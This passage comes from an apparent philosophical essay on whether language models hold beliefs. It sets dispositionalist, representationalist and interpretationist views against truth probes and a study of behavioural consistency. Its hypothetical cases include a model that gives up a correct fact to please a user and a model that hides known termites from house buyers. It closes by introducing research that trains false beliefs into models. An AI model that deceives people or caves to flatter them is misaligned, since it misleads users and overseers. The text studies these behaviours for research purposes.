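Gendler (2007), in *Alief and Belief*, would describe Juliet's case differently. One of her examples is a glass walkway 4,000 feet above the floor of the Grand Canyon. Visitors who step onto it must believe it will hold them, but some grip the sides in fear. Gendler says these visitors "alieve" that they are in danger. An alief is a mental state that links an impression, a feeling and a readiness to act by association. Something in the person's surroundings or thoughts activates it automatically. In an experiment she cites, people watched someone pour sugar into two bottles and then labeled one of them sodium cyanide. They were still reluctant to eat from that bottle.

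Gendler argues that these people aren't pretending, unsure or forgetful, since they can be thinking of the truth while they hesitate. On her account, Juliet has egalitarian beliefs and racist aliefs. She separates the two mainly because beliefs respond to evidence, whereas aliefs change only as habits do.

Schwitzgebel doubts that the mind divides so neatly. Someone who starts parking in a new lot may soon walk the right way without thinking about it, so automatic reactions respond to evidence too. Considered judgments can also resist evidence, especially when they are tied to a person's politics. He agrees with Gendler that the frightened visitor believes the glass is solid, because the fear affects only a narrow range of reactions. The visitor doesn't conclude that the glass is about to break, whereas Juliet does draw conclusions about particular students and job applicants. Albahari (2014)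 takes a middle position, accepting that aliefs exist but using them to explain less than Gendler does.

A model's "yes" to the Sting question could be something like an alief, triggered by the name of his band. Gendler's term doesn't strictly apply, because she describes alief as a state of a conscious subject and her standard cases include feelings. The closest equivalent may be the difference between a model's immediate answer and its answer after writing out some reasoning. If a model says "yes" at once but "no" after three sentences of reasoning, Gendler's approach would favor "no" as its belief. Schwitzgebel would count both answers and describe the model according to which one its other behavior resembles. His approach seems safer here, because a model that relies on its quick answers in most of its work will make the mistakes that go with them, even if it reasons well when asked.

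### What a probe can contribute

The standard example of a disposition is the fragility of a glass. McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, distinguishes the disposition from its manifestation, which is shattering, and from its causal basis, the properties of the glass that make it shatter when struck. A glass wrapped in foam doesn't break when dropped, but it is still fragile; the foam masks the disposition. Someone who examined the glass closely enough could discover that it was fragile without breaking it.

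A truth probe might help in a similar way, by revealing the physical basis of a disposition that something is masking. In the pressured-agreement case, researchers could remove whatever blocks the signal behind the model's plain answer. If the model then says Canberra again, it had the disposition all along. Representationalists would run this experiment to find out whether the signal plays the role of a belief, while dispositionalists would run it to find out what the model would say without the obstacle.

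A probe can also be evidence about dispositions that nobody has tested. Suppose researchers find 200 conflicts between a probe and a model's answers, and follow up each one with a broad set of questions and tasks. In 150 of them, the model's other behavior agrees with the probe. When a similar conflict turns up later, there is a 75% chance that the model's other behavior will agree with the probe, and the researchers may not need to run all the tests.

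Researchers usually check probes against the truth, but a dispositionalist would check them against the rest of the model's behavior. The two checks can give different results on popular misconceptions, where *The Confidence Manifold* found that activations revealed the correct answer while the model confidently gave the wrong one. If the model also relied on the misconception when giving advice and drawing conclusions, a dispositionalist would say that it believed the misconception. A probe that detected the correct answer would then be wrong about what the model believed.

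If we knew all the relevant dispositions, a probe would add nothing. Schwitzgebel thinks that at that point there are "no further facts to report." But we can test only a small sample of what a model would do, so evidence about the rest is still useful.

### The perfect concealer

Someone might hold a belief and never show it. Hilary Putnam imagined "super-spartans" who feel pain but don't express it as other people do, and Galen Strawson imagined creatures that have beliefs and desires about the weather but can't act on them. Such cases seem to refute any view that equates a mental state with a pattern of behavior.

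Schwitzgebel answers that behavior is only one part of the profile. A person who hides a belief perfectly may still think about it silently, draw conclusions from it and be surprised if it turns out to be false. She also has an excuse for not showing it, such as a strong wish to keep it secret. Strawson's creatures have an excuse too, since they are incapable of acting.

This answer is less secure for a language model, because we can't assume that it has silent thoughts or feelings of surprise. Still, most concealment would leave traces in behavior. Suppose a model is selling a house that it knows has termites, and it tells buyers there are none. It would also have to steer them away from an inspection. A model that believed the house was sound would have no reason to do that, so its tendencies would be different.

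The difficult case is a model that behaves in every possible situation as if it believed the house was sound, while an internal signal represents the house as infested. On a view that counts only outward behavior, the model believes the house is sound. Schwitzgebel's view allows another answer if the signal leads to further inner conclusions, such as that the house needs treatment or is worth less than its price, because those could count as cognitive dispositions. But researchers would have to find them in the activations and justify calling them conclusions, which is much of what representationalists are trying to do.

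The case therefore brings Schwitzgebel's account closer to representationalism without refuting it. No experiment could establish with certainty that a model fits this case, because researchers can't observe the model in every possible situation.

### Belief without experience

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish narrow dispositionalism, which doesn't require experiences, from wide dispositionalism, which does. On a narrow view they take from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, to believe something is to tend to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if it and your other beliefs were true. Their main examples are language agents, which combine a language model with written records of observations, goals and plans. One agent in a simulated town had the goal of organizing a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents and asked them what activities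 they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such agents have beliefs on any plausible narrow view.

On Schwitzgebel's wide view, which includes experiences in the profile, a system without them could at most be a borderline believer, however well it matched the rest. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini know of no argument from him that a profile with experiences explains more than one with only behavioral and cognitive dispositions. They also point out that if aliens visited us, we could plausibly know that they had beliefs while being unsure whether they were conscious.

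When he discusses language models, Schwitzgebel uses "belief*" for a kind of belief that doesn't require consciousness. A model believes* a claim if it meets roughly four conditions.

1. It consistently asserts the claim when someone asks about it directly.
2. It often asserts the claim when it is relevant to something else the model is writing.
3. It rarely denies the claim, says that it doesn't know, or asserts something that obviously conflicts with it.
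4. When the claim and its other beliefs* plainly imply something relevant, it usually asserts that too, and comes to believe* it.

Schwitzgebel tried this on GPT-4. When he told it that Nice was the capital of France, it contradicted him. It then used the fact that Paris is the capital to suggest other places for a tourist who wanted to avoid the capital. He thought GPT-4 might believe* that Paris is the capital. But he didn't think it believed* that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, which is correct, or that iron or technetium is. He expected that as models became steadier, people would find it useful to talk about what the models believe* and would gradually drop the asterisk.

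None of the four conditions refers to activations, and a single answer can't satisfy them. Whether a model is conscious makes little difference to a probe-answer conflict. If a model has no experiences, we should say that it believes* one claim or the other, but we would use the same tests to decide which.

A more serious worry is that a model's dispositions may not occur together as reliably as a person's do. Schwitzgebel thinks belief is a useful concept because people who have some of the dispositions in a profile tend to have many of the others. If a model says that Australia's capital is Canberra and we can then predict 19 of its next 20 responses on the topic, "it believes that the capital is Canberra" is a good summary. If we can predict only 11, it would be better to describe the responses one by one.

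### The dispute over inner representations

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, raises three problems for representationalists. The first is causal specification. When Cynthia gets up from the couch to fetch a beer, the cause could be her representation that there is beer in the fridge, that there is beer in the refrigerator door, or that there are at least three bottles of a certain brand in there. If the possible contents vary in nine ways, with ten options for each, there are a billion candidates, and Cynthia might readily agree to any of them. If beliefs are distinct stored representations, there should be an exact answer about which one caused her to get up. Schwitzgebel thinks there isn't, just as no single sentence gives the cause of the First World War.

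A representationalist could reply that Cynthia has one detailed representation, something like an annotated map of her kitchen. Schwitzgebel objects that it would imply too much. A map containing a triangle implies that the triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, but someone who doesn't know geometry may not believe this. Nobody could use such a detailed representation all at once either, so we would have to ask which part Cynthia used, and the original problem would return.

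Probes raise a version of this problem. A researcher chooses the sentence "Sting is a police officer", and the probe classifies it as true or false. But the signal might just as well be about Sting working in law enforcement or wearing a uniform. This is a serious problem mainly for strict versions of representationalism, which require an exact sentence. If reversing the signal changes a range of related answers in sensible ways, it seems fair to attribute a belief to the model and describe it approximately.

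The problem of tacit belief is how many beliefs a person has stored. Someone who believes that there are eight planets might also have stored the beliefs that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and fewer than 127, or might infer them when asked. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that psychologists can find out by measuring response times, because people should usually confirm a stored belief faster than one they have to infer. Response times won't settle this for a language model, which passes each token through the same number of layers whatever the question. Researchers might instead look at how early in the layers a verdict becomes readable, though a verdict could appear late for reasons other than inference.

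Schwitzgebel's remaining problem is indiscrete belief. In college he knew the last name of his roommate's best friend. Over the years he went from recalling it easily to only recognizing it to forgetting it completely, and the belief didn't disappear at any precise moment. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that a representation can stay in storage while becoming harder to reach, so a belief can fade without being half stored. This reply seems right, but it only gives a second description of the same facts, and the example doesn't favor either description.

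Their own objection to dispositionalism is that it describes patterns without explaining them. A fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it. Likewise, they argue, a disposition produces behavior only if some mental event triggers it. If that event is the activation of a representation, then representations explain the behavior.

They support this with experiments. In one, people read sentences such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8" and then saw a "3" too briefly to notice it. They responded faster to an "8" afterwards, but seeing an "8" didn't speed up their response to a "3". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum take this as evidence of an automatic inference from the sentence's structure. In another kind of experiment, people rank a set of items, such as music albums, and choose one of two that they ranked about equally. When they rank the items again, the chosen one moves up and the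 rejected one moves down. The change is larger in people whose amnesia prevents them from remembering their first ranking, which suggests that an unconscious process changes attitudes according to its own laws.

Schwitzgebel replies that a deep explanation is valuable only when there is good evidence for the deep structure. We have good evidence that the visual system represents motion, but he thinks we have no good evidence that every belief involves a stored representation with the same content. He compares assuming such representations to insisting that extraverts must have an inner switch set to "E" because we would otherwise lack a causal explanation of their behavior. He allows that matching representations might turn out to be present whenever people believe something, but he wouldn't define belief in terms of them.

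The experiments show that people's minds contain more structure than a list of tendencies can capture, but not that believing consists in having that structure. A dispositionalist can accept that the structure explains the tendencies. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum have a stronger argument about prediction. Knowing why a model's dispositions go together helps us predict what it will do in situations unlike any that researchers have tested, and we can't learn why from the dispositions alone.

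Schwitzgebel says he would abandon dispositionalism if scientists could point to the structure a person has whenever she believes, for example, that her daughter is at school. Such a discovery might come sooner for language models than for people, because researchers can read and alter every activation. So far they have found truth signals that vary in how broadly they apply and how much they influence the output, but nothing close to a structure that is present whenever a model believes a given claim.

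### Which tests would decide the three cases

In the Sting case, the only behavioral evidence is one response to one wording, so a dispositionalist would want more before saying what the model believes. Researchers could first ask whether Sting is a plumber or a dentist, because some models say "yes" to nearly everything. They could then ask what his occupation is and whether he can arrest people, and have the model write his biography or recommend guests for a concert and a police conference.

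| What the further tests find | What a dispositionalist should say |
|---|---|
| The model also says that he is a plumber and a dentist | The "yes" is a habit of agreeing and says little about Sting |
| It treats him as a musician everywhere else | It believes that he is a musician, and the "yes" is an isolated lapse |
| It treats him as a police officer everywhere | It believes that he is a police officer, whatever the probe's output |
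| It treats him as a musician in some kinds of task and a police officer in others | It is in between, and we should say which tasks go which way |

The probe's confidence matters only for predicting these results. A "no" at 97% would make the second row more likely than a "no" at 55%, provided the probe's high-confidence readings had matched the model's wider behavior in the past.

In the pressured-agreement case, the model has part of the profile for believing that Canberra is the capital, since it gives that answer when asked plainly. But it doesn't object when the user denies it. Gilbert Ryle, whose work inspired Schwitzgebel's account, listed objecting to such denials among the dispositions of someone who believes that the ice is thin. Whether the model's failure to object counts against belief depends on whether the user's insistence excuses it, as stinginess excuses Joe.

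Researchers could test how far the failure spreads. After the model has agreed that the capital is Sydney, they could ask it in the same conversation to plan a visit to the national parliament. They could also give it a reason to disagree by having the user say that she has a geography exam tomorrow and wants to know about any mistakes. If the model sends her to Canberra and corrects her mistake, it believes that the capital is Canberra, and a tendency to agree was masking that belief. If it plans the trip to Sydney and draws other conclusions from the false claim, the failure is too broad to be explained by masking. The model's belief may then have changed for the length of the conversation, or its dispositions may be too mixed for a simple description.

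How often the failure would occur matters too. People are rarely held at gunpoint, so what they say there tells us little about what they believe. But users often disagree with chatbots, and if a model gives up a fact whenever someone mildly objects, those conversations are too common to treat as exceptions. It would then be more accurate to say that the model knows the capital is Canberra but only partly believes it. An internal signal that marked "Sydney" as false would support the claim that the model knows this, but it wouldn't change how we describe the model's tendencies.

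The unused-signal case is the easiest for a dispositionalist. If altering the signal changes nothing that the model would say, do or conclude, the signal underlies no disposition in the profile, and what the model believes depends on the rest of its behavior. Researchers would still need to test more than ordinary questions, because a signal that has no effect on short answers might affect long reasoning, or matter only after the model has seen a few worked examples. If the model could use the signal only after further training, that would show how easily it could acquire a belief. It wouldn't have the belief yet, just as a person who could learn a fact in five minutes doesn't yet believe it.

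## Interpretationism: belief as the best overall explanation of behavior

Stingy Joe tells a thirsty guest that he has no beer because he believes there is some in the fridge and doesn't want to share it. Dispositionalists treat his stinginess as an excuse for lacking a disposition that usually goes with the belief, while interpretationists make desires part of the account of belief itself. On their view, a system's beliefs and desires are whichever combination makes the best rational sense of everything it does.

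The view comes mainly from the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. Davidson asked how someone could interpret a stranger's language from scratch. If the stranger says the same sentence whenever it rains, we can take it to mean "it's raining" only by assuming that she believes it is raining, so we have to work out her meanings and her beliefs together. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Davidson's conclusion that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's beliefs is "all there is to learn". Dennett thought that if we can predict a system's behavior well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, it is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

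Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, quote a version of interpretationism that Goldstein and Lederman proposed in a 2025 paper about ChatGPT. In their version, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational predicts its actions "sufficiently well".

### Beliefs and desires as a package

Goldstein and Levinstein describe beliefs and desires as a "package deal" for interpretationists in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. A system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are the claims that would have to be true for its actions to promote those goals. For example, walking to the fridge is evidence that a person thinks there is beer in it, but only if they want beer.

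Some dispositionalists, such as Stalnaker, also define belief and desire in terms of each other, so dispositionalism and interpretationism overlap. But Schwitzgebel's dispositional profile for a single belief can be checked more or less on its own, while an interpretationist compares whole sets of beliefs and desires and prefers the one that makes the system most rational.

Speaking is one of the actions that a package of beliefs and desires has to explain. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, points out that people ask questions because they want to know something and believe the hearer may know it. An answer likewise depends on the speaker's beliefs and what she wants to achieve. A false answer can therefore come from a false belief or from a true belief combined with a wish to please.

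Suppose a model agrees with a user that the capital of Australia is Sydney. At least three combinations of beliefs and desires explain this, and they imply different behavior in other situations.

| Situation | Believes it is Sydney, wants to inform | Believes it is Canberra, wants to please | Believes it is Canberra until the user persuades it, wants to inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone asks for the capital plainly | Sydney | Canberra | Canberra |
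| The user says it is Sydney | agrees | agrees | agrees |
| The user says it is Melbourne | corrects the user to "Sydney" | agrees | agrees |
| The user says it is Sydney, and the model then looks up the parliament's opening hours with a tool whose use she can't see | searches for Sydney | searches for Canberra | searches for Sydney |

The first package doesn't fit a model that says "Canberra" when asked plainly. The other two packages differ only in the last row, where pleasing the user and acting on the truth no longer conflict.

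An interpretationist can't say that a model wishes to please just to keep crediting it with one belief. If the model has that wish, it should also agree with users about other subjects, praise weak essays and correct users who clearly want correction. If it gives in only about Australia, a wish to please is a poor explanation. The interpretationist's test is therefore stricter than asking whether a failure has an excuse, because the excuse must also predict the model's other behavior.

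### What makes an explanation good

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) explains why a falling apple doesn't want to reach the ground, even though we could describe almost anything in terms of beliefs and desires. A good explanation makes accurate predictions, covers a wide range of circumstances and is easy to use. A desire to fall would predict nothing new about the apple, since we have no independent way to tell when it has that desire. But if we know that a friend wants coffee, we can predict that she will want less after three cups. Atomic physics would predict her behavior more accurately, but nobody could do the calculation.

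An explanation can meet this standard and still leave some behavior unexplained. People's beliefs and desires don't explain why they shiver, misspeak or invent memories. Lederman and Mahowald allow language models similar lapses. Suppose we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, and it adds, with no evidence, that Lu teaches at Harvard. Attributing that belief to the model still helps us predict that it will say Lu's office is in Cambridge. The attribution would stop being useful if the model's further answers about Lu contradicted one another badly enough, and a model whose answers were that inconsistent on every subject would have no beliefs at all.

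On this view, people can also be wrong about which explanation is best. Someone who talked to ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that produced replies by matching patterns in the user's text, might become convinced that it had opinions. Lederman and Mahowald say that thinking of it as a lookup table (a list that pairs each input with a reply) predicts its behavior better, including its blunders. ELIZA therefore has no beliefs, even if the user thinks it does.

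### The lookup-table machine

ELIZA is an easy case because it converses badly. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a lookup table that converses well. Its programmers write out every sensible conversation that could fit into, say, an hour. Each time someone types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches everything said so far and prints the next line. Block thought this machine would have no intelligence of its own, since the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

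Nobody could build this machine, because if a user could choose among 100 remarks at each of ten turns, it would need 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, stored replies for the tenth turn alone. But it is a problem for any view on which behavior settles what a system believes. We could easily predict its replies by supposing that it had the beliefs of a sensible person, whereas predicting them from the table would require the whole table. By Lederman and Mahowald's criteria, the machine seems to have beliefs, at least for as long as its stored conversations last.

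Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe William Child's distinction between two forms of interpretationism. Pure interpretationists think that a system has certain beliefs if we can interpret it as having them. Supplemented interpretationists add that some background conditions must also hold. One reason is that a thermometer might otherwise count as believing that it is 20 degrees. Dennett responds that attributing beliefs must explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or as a device built for a purpose. This rules out the thermometer, which we understand perfectly well as a device, but it doesn't clearly rule out Block's machine, because knowing how that machine works hardly helps anyone predict what it will say.

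An interpretationist can deny that the machine has beliefs only by adding a condition on its inner workings. One possible condition is that answers depending on the same fact must come from a shared inner state. The machine fails this condition because each of its answers is a separate table entry. If someone edits the table so that the machine says the Australian parliament is in Sydney, its answers about the capital or where to fly to see a debate stay the same. In a system that met the condition, changing the shared state would change all of these answers together.

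Real language models can't be tables of this kind. A model with 8 billion parameters can't store 10²⁰ separate replies, so it must produce many of them from shared parts. But its answers about a particular fact may still come from several states. To find out, researchers would have to change a candidate state and see which answers changed, much as a representationalist would.

### May the interpreter look inside?

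A pure interpretationist holds that nothing inside a model makes it true that the model believes something. The interpreter may still use a probe, as a dispositionalist would, to predict behavior that nobody has observed.

Goldstein and Levinstein think that internal access gives representationalists an advantage. We have much less behavioral evidence about language models than about people, but we have "perfect internal access" to the models. Goldstein and Levinstein expect that as researchers learn what the inner representations do, it will become more obvious to representationalists whether models have beliefs. If beliefs are inner states, internal access can make up for limited behavioral evidence, but it helps a pure interpretationist only by improving predictions of behavior. Friedman and Duede, who want to study behavior first, respond that even perfect internal access may be neither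 necessary nor sufficient.

The behavioral evidence lacks variety more than quantity. Researchers can put thousands of questions to copies of the same model, each with no memory of the others, which nobody can do with a person. But they usually lack a record of the model pursuing its own projects over months, in circumstances where a false belief would have bad consequences for it.

Lederman and Mahowald don't expect better methods of examining models to weaken the case that models have beliefs, just as neuroscience hasn't shown that people lack beliefs. So far, explanations based on a model's internal workings usually require training additional complex models and are hard to use. If researchers could someday accurately predict a model's replies from a signal for the correct capital and a component that makes it agree with the user, that explanation would be simple too. But the signal would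 look much like a true belief and the component like a wish to please, so the explanation would support the interpretationist's.

### Goldstein and Levinstein's verdict on language models

Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have beliefs on this view. One doubt is that producing only text may not count as acting, but they reply that a person could live entirely through text and still have beliefs. They also cite games in which models seem to plan. In one, the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. GPT-3 tended to offer more after playing the other role.

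Coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs, provide stronger evidence. They break a goal into steps, write code, test it and change the plan when it fails, so it is natural to say that such an agent believes a file contains an error and wants to fix it. One objection is that users set the agent's goals, but this is weak, since employees also adopt goals that other people set. The agent also usually starts each session without memories, and its training may have given it a mix of tendencies rather than a consistent set of desires. Inconsistent tendencies are a more serious problem than user-set goals, because an interpretationist can infer an agent's beliefs from its behavior only if its desires stay fixed for long enough.

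Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the claim that language models have beliefs. If a small change in wording changes what a model says, there may be no single set of beliefs and desires that explains its answers. One response is to treat each conversation as a separate agent with its own beliefs, which raises the question of whose beliefs we are inferring. Another is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things to achieve it. If so, unstable answers are evidence that the model lies, not that it lacks beliefs.

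The second response would count many conflicts between probes and answers as lies, so it needs careful testing. Variation in a model's answers suggests a wish to please only if it follows what users want to hear.

### One number behind sixteen responses

Smolin and Wilder tested how well beliefs predict a model's behavior, without taking a position on whether interpretationism is correct. For decisions that depend on one unknown yes/no fact, they asked whether a single number could represent the model's degree of belief in that fact.

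The researchers used 500 cases in each of three areas. In the medical cases, the model read a patient's age, blood pressure history and other details from a US health survey, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the social cases, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and the unknown was whether a particular player was one. In the scientific cases, it had to predict which of two conditions in a survey experiment would produce the higher average result. For each case, the researchers asked for 16 responses.

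| Kind of response | Number | Example for a kidney patient |
|---|---|---|
| Report of probability | 3 | a number from 0 to 1, a five-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or one of five ranges |
| Plain decision | 1 | whether to screen the patient |
| Decision with a stated threshold | 4 | screen if the probability of disease is at least 20% |
| Decision with stated costs | 4 | missing a case is four times as bad as screening a healthy patient |
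| Bet | 4 | gain 4 points if the patient has the disease and lose 1 point otherwise |

The last three examples describe the same choice. If z is the probability of disease, the bet has a positive expected value when 4z > 1 − z, or z > 0.2. The researchers used matched sets like this for thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

They then gave each case a hidden number z between 0 and 1, which stands for the model's degree of belief, and assumed that it influences every decision through

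logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · logit(z)

Here a = 1 means that the model takes the action, such as screening the patient, and logit(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 0.5 and rises with p. Each kind of decision has its own α and β, which stay the same across cases. β must be positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes the action more likely. The model's decision threshold is logit(z) = −α/β, where it is equally likely to act or not.

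Suppose β = 2 and α = 2.77, which puts the threshold at 20%. The model screens a patient with z = 0.3 about 75% of the time and a patient with z = 0.1 about 17% of the time. A model with β = 0.5 and the same threshold screens them 57% and 40% of the time, so its decisions depend only weakly on its degree of belief. Smolin and Wilder found this weak, noisy pattern in less capable models, while stronger models behaved more as if they had a sharp threshold.

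Without such restrictions, the test would be meaningless, because a flexible enough formula could encode any behavior in one number. The researchers also assumed that the 16 responses are independent once z is fixed, so z has to account for any dependence among them.

### How well the number predicted behavior

The researchers fitted the formula on some of the cases and tested it on others. For each test case, they estimated z from the three probability reports alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions, or estimated z from the decisions and used it to predict the reports. They scored the predictions by concordance, which extends AUC to responses with more than two possible values, so 0.5 again means guessing and 1 means perfect prediction.

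The study covered nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. For the most capable ones, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation in responses. Weaker models generally scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number per case didn't detectably improve the predictions, and neither did a more flexible formula.

In a harder test, the researchers predicted a kind of decision that they hadn't used to fit the formula, in a subject area that they hadn't used either. For example, they could fit the formula on thresholds and costs in the medical and social cases, then use it to predict bets about survey experiments. The predictions remained highly accurate for the strongest models but became considerably worse for weaker ones. Lederman and Mahowald think a good explanation should make predictions that carry over to new cases in this way.

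Asking a strong model for a probability was a good way to measure z. For the best models, that probability alone gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance that all the other responses gave together. It was much less informative about weaker models.

Weaker models also set different thresholds for equivalent choices, often needing a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow an instruction about screening. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even these models can have something like degrees of belief, but that they don't hold these as probabilities or convert them consistently into numbers or decisions. A model might therefore report a probability of 0.3 and act as if it were 0.2 without any hidden belief that contradicts its report.

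The results are limited to single decisions in which a model had no obvious reason to say something it took to be false. A model that consistently misrepresented its view in all 16 responses would also have looked coherent. The researchers dropped cases in which any of a model's responses didn't follow the required format, which left Llama 3.1 70B with 63% of the Werewolf cases. They acknowledge that a skeptic could accept every prediction and still deny that the models have beliefs.

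### How reasoning changes the number

The models wrote out their reasoning before responding, and they could reach different conclusions on different attempts. To measure this, Smolin and Wilder took 30 cases from each area and had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each reason through every case five separate times. They then continued from each piece of reasoning five times, asking for a probability. That gave 30 × 5 × 5 = 750 answers for each model in each area.

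Answers to the same case varied less when they followed the same piece of reasoning than when they followed different pieces. Differences between the pieces typically accounted for about half of the variation. Suppose five pieces of reasoning about one patient lead to average probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The model can then be fairly settled after each piece, even though it has no settled answer before it starts reasoning.

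In a second version, the models wrote 20 pieces of reasoning per case, and the researchers collected all 16 responses after each. Reports and decisions usually predicted each other better after the same piece of reasoning than after different pieces about the same case. They still predicted each other somewhat after different pieces, so the models also had tendencies that were common across attempts.

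When a probe's reading conflicts with a model's answer, it matters when researchers took the reading. A probe that reads the activations at the end of a question may give a patient a 20% probability of disease, and the model may answer "50%" after 300 words of reasoning. An interpretationist could say that the model changed its mind while reasoning. The conflict is evidence that the answer went against the model's belief only if the probe still gives 20% when the model answers.

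### What a probe would add to the experiment

Smolin and Wilder used no probes. They leave open whether beliefs require a particular inner state, and they see behavioral tests as a way to specify what to look for inside a model. The natural next step would be to train a truth probe, apply it to a statement such as "This patient has kidney disease", and treat its output as a seventeenth response.

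| Possible result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The probe's output follows z and doesn't improve predictions of the model's decisions | The probe detects the belief that the behavior already reveals |
| The probe improves predictions of the decisions | The model acts on something that its other responses, summed up in one number, don't reveal |
| The probe predicts who has the disease better than z does, but doesn't improve predictions of the decisions | The activations contain information that the model doesn't act on in these tasks |

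The last result would be a version of the unused-signal case. Smolin and Wilder ran a related check, testing whether a model's decisions carried information about the true outcome beyond what z carried. For the most capable models, the decisions added very little, with an average relative violation below 5%, so z captured nearly all the relevant information those models acted on. The check does not detect information in the activations that did not affect the model's decisions.

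Researchers could test the supplemented view by intervening on the signal. If they pushed the activations toward "has the disease", a system with one shared state should become more willing to screen the patient, accept the bet and report a high probability, all as if z had risen by the same amount. If only the probability report changed, the signal would affect reporting but not the other decisions.

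A probe would be most useful in a version of the experiment where the model had a reason to mislead. For example, researchers could give the model points for convincing a buyer that a house is sound, and also ask it to choose an insurance policy for the same house on its own behalf. They could then compare the probe's output with the z that best explains each set of responses.

### When two interpretations fit equally well

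The formula gives a simple example of indeterminacy, in which the evidence supports two interpretations equally. Suppose a patient has z = 0.3 in the model with β = 2 and α = 2.77. If we double logit(z) for every patient and halve β, this patient's z becomes about 0.155, and the model's threshold falls from 20% to about 6%. But α + β · logit(z) stays the same, so the formula predicts the same decisions.

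We could describe the model as thinking the disease fairly likely and wanting to screen at 20%, or as thinking it about half as likely and being more anxious not to miss a case. We can't tell from its decisions alone which description is right, because the difference in desire makes up for the difference in belief.

Smolin and Wilder fix the scale by assuming that the probabilities a model reports average out to z. This is reasonable if the model reports sincerely, but it gives the model's reports a special role in determining its beliefs. The model's instructions provide some independent evidence about the scale. If researchers tell the model to screen at 20%, it follows that instruction only under the first description. An interpretationist may prefer that description because it makes the model more rational and cooperative, but that reason fails if the model ignores instructions. A probe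 may not fix the scale any better, because its confidence needn't match the model's.

Davidson compared differences like this to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius, where two sets of numbers describe the same temperatures. The comparison works for the scale of z, but it is harder to accept when the model is lying under one interpretation and mistaken under the other.

The model discussed earlier behaves in every possible situation as if a house had no termites, although an internal signal marks the house as infested. It may believe that the house has no termites, or it may believe that the house is infested and want never to reveal this. Both explanations predict all of its behavior. A pure interpretationist can say that the first is correct because it is simpler, or that there is no fact about which is correct. The signal can't settle the question, because on this view it isn't part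 of what makes something a belief.

Most ties are less complete and arise because researchers have run too few tests. The two remaining explanations of pressured agreement fit the model's behavior equally well until it had to search for the parliament in private. In cases like these, there is a fact about what the model believes, and a probe can help us find it if its past readings have predicted how models behave in further tests. The probe breaks the tie in our evidence, but the model's wider behavior still determines what it believes.

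When both packages explain the behavior equally well, a supplemented interpretationist can use the internal signal to choose between them, but only if the signal helps produce the behavior. If reversing the termite signal makes the model start warning buyers, the model was using the signal to work out what to hide, and the second package describes it better. If reversing it has no effect, the signal gives no reason to prefer either package. This position seems the most sensible, though it is a sizable concession to representationalism. Goldstein and Levinstein mention a further possibility, that language models differ so much from familiar minds that our concepts don't settle how to describe them. That would be a reason to report what the model does and how its signals affect its behavior, without using the word "belief".

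### What the model believes in the three cases

In the Sting case, an interpretationist has one answer from a small model and no obvious goal that a false "yes" would serve, so a true belief plus a wish to deceive is a poor explanation. If the model treats Sting as a musician in most other tasks, the best explanation includes that belief and treats the "yes" as a lapse, like a slip of the tongue. If it consistently treats him as a police officer, it has a false belief. If its answers about him follow no pattern, it has no belief about his job. This last outcome is possible because Smolin and Wilder found that one number predicted weaker models' responses much less well, and the models in the 2023 experiment were far less capable than today's strongest ones. The probe's "no" doesn't change any of these conclusions, whether its confidence is 55% or 97%, although a confident reading might suggest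 which further tests to run first.

In the pressured-agreement case, the model's answer of "Canberra" when asked plainly rules out a standing belief that the capital is Sydney. The best explanation is probably that it has a true belief and a wish to please, provided that the wish also predicts its behavior with other users and on other subjects. If the model later relied on "Sydney" where the user couldn't see or benefit from it, the better explanation would be that the user had persuaded it. The internal signal that marks "Sydney" as false supports the wish-to-please explanation to the extent that it has predicted such private behavior before.

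The unused-signal case is the reverse of Block's machine, which behaves like a believer but lacks the right inner workings. Here the model has an accurate internal signal, but the signal explains none of its behavior. A pure interpretationist ignores the signal. A supplemented interpretationist reaches the same verdict, because on that view the right inner workings are an extra requirement for systems that we can already interpret as believers, not a substitute for behavior. On both views, the model has whatever beliefs belong to the package of beliefs and desires that best explains its answers and actions, even if the signal is right and one of those beliefs is false.

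## False facts planted by training: a test of the three views

The three views give internal signals different weight. Seeing how much this matters in practice requires behavioral and internal evidence about the same claims. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) collected both in *Believe It or Not*. They prompted, edited or trained language models to treat false claims as true, such as the claim that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They then measured how widely the models relied on each claim, how well the models defended it, and whether their activations represented it the same way as known truths.

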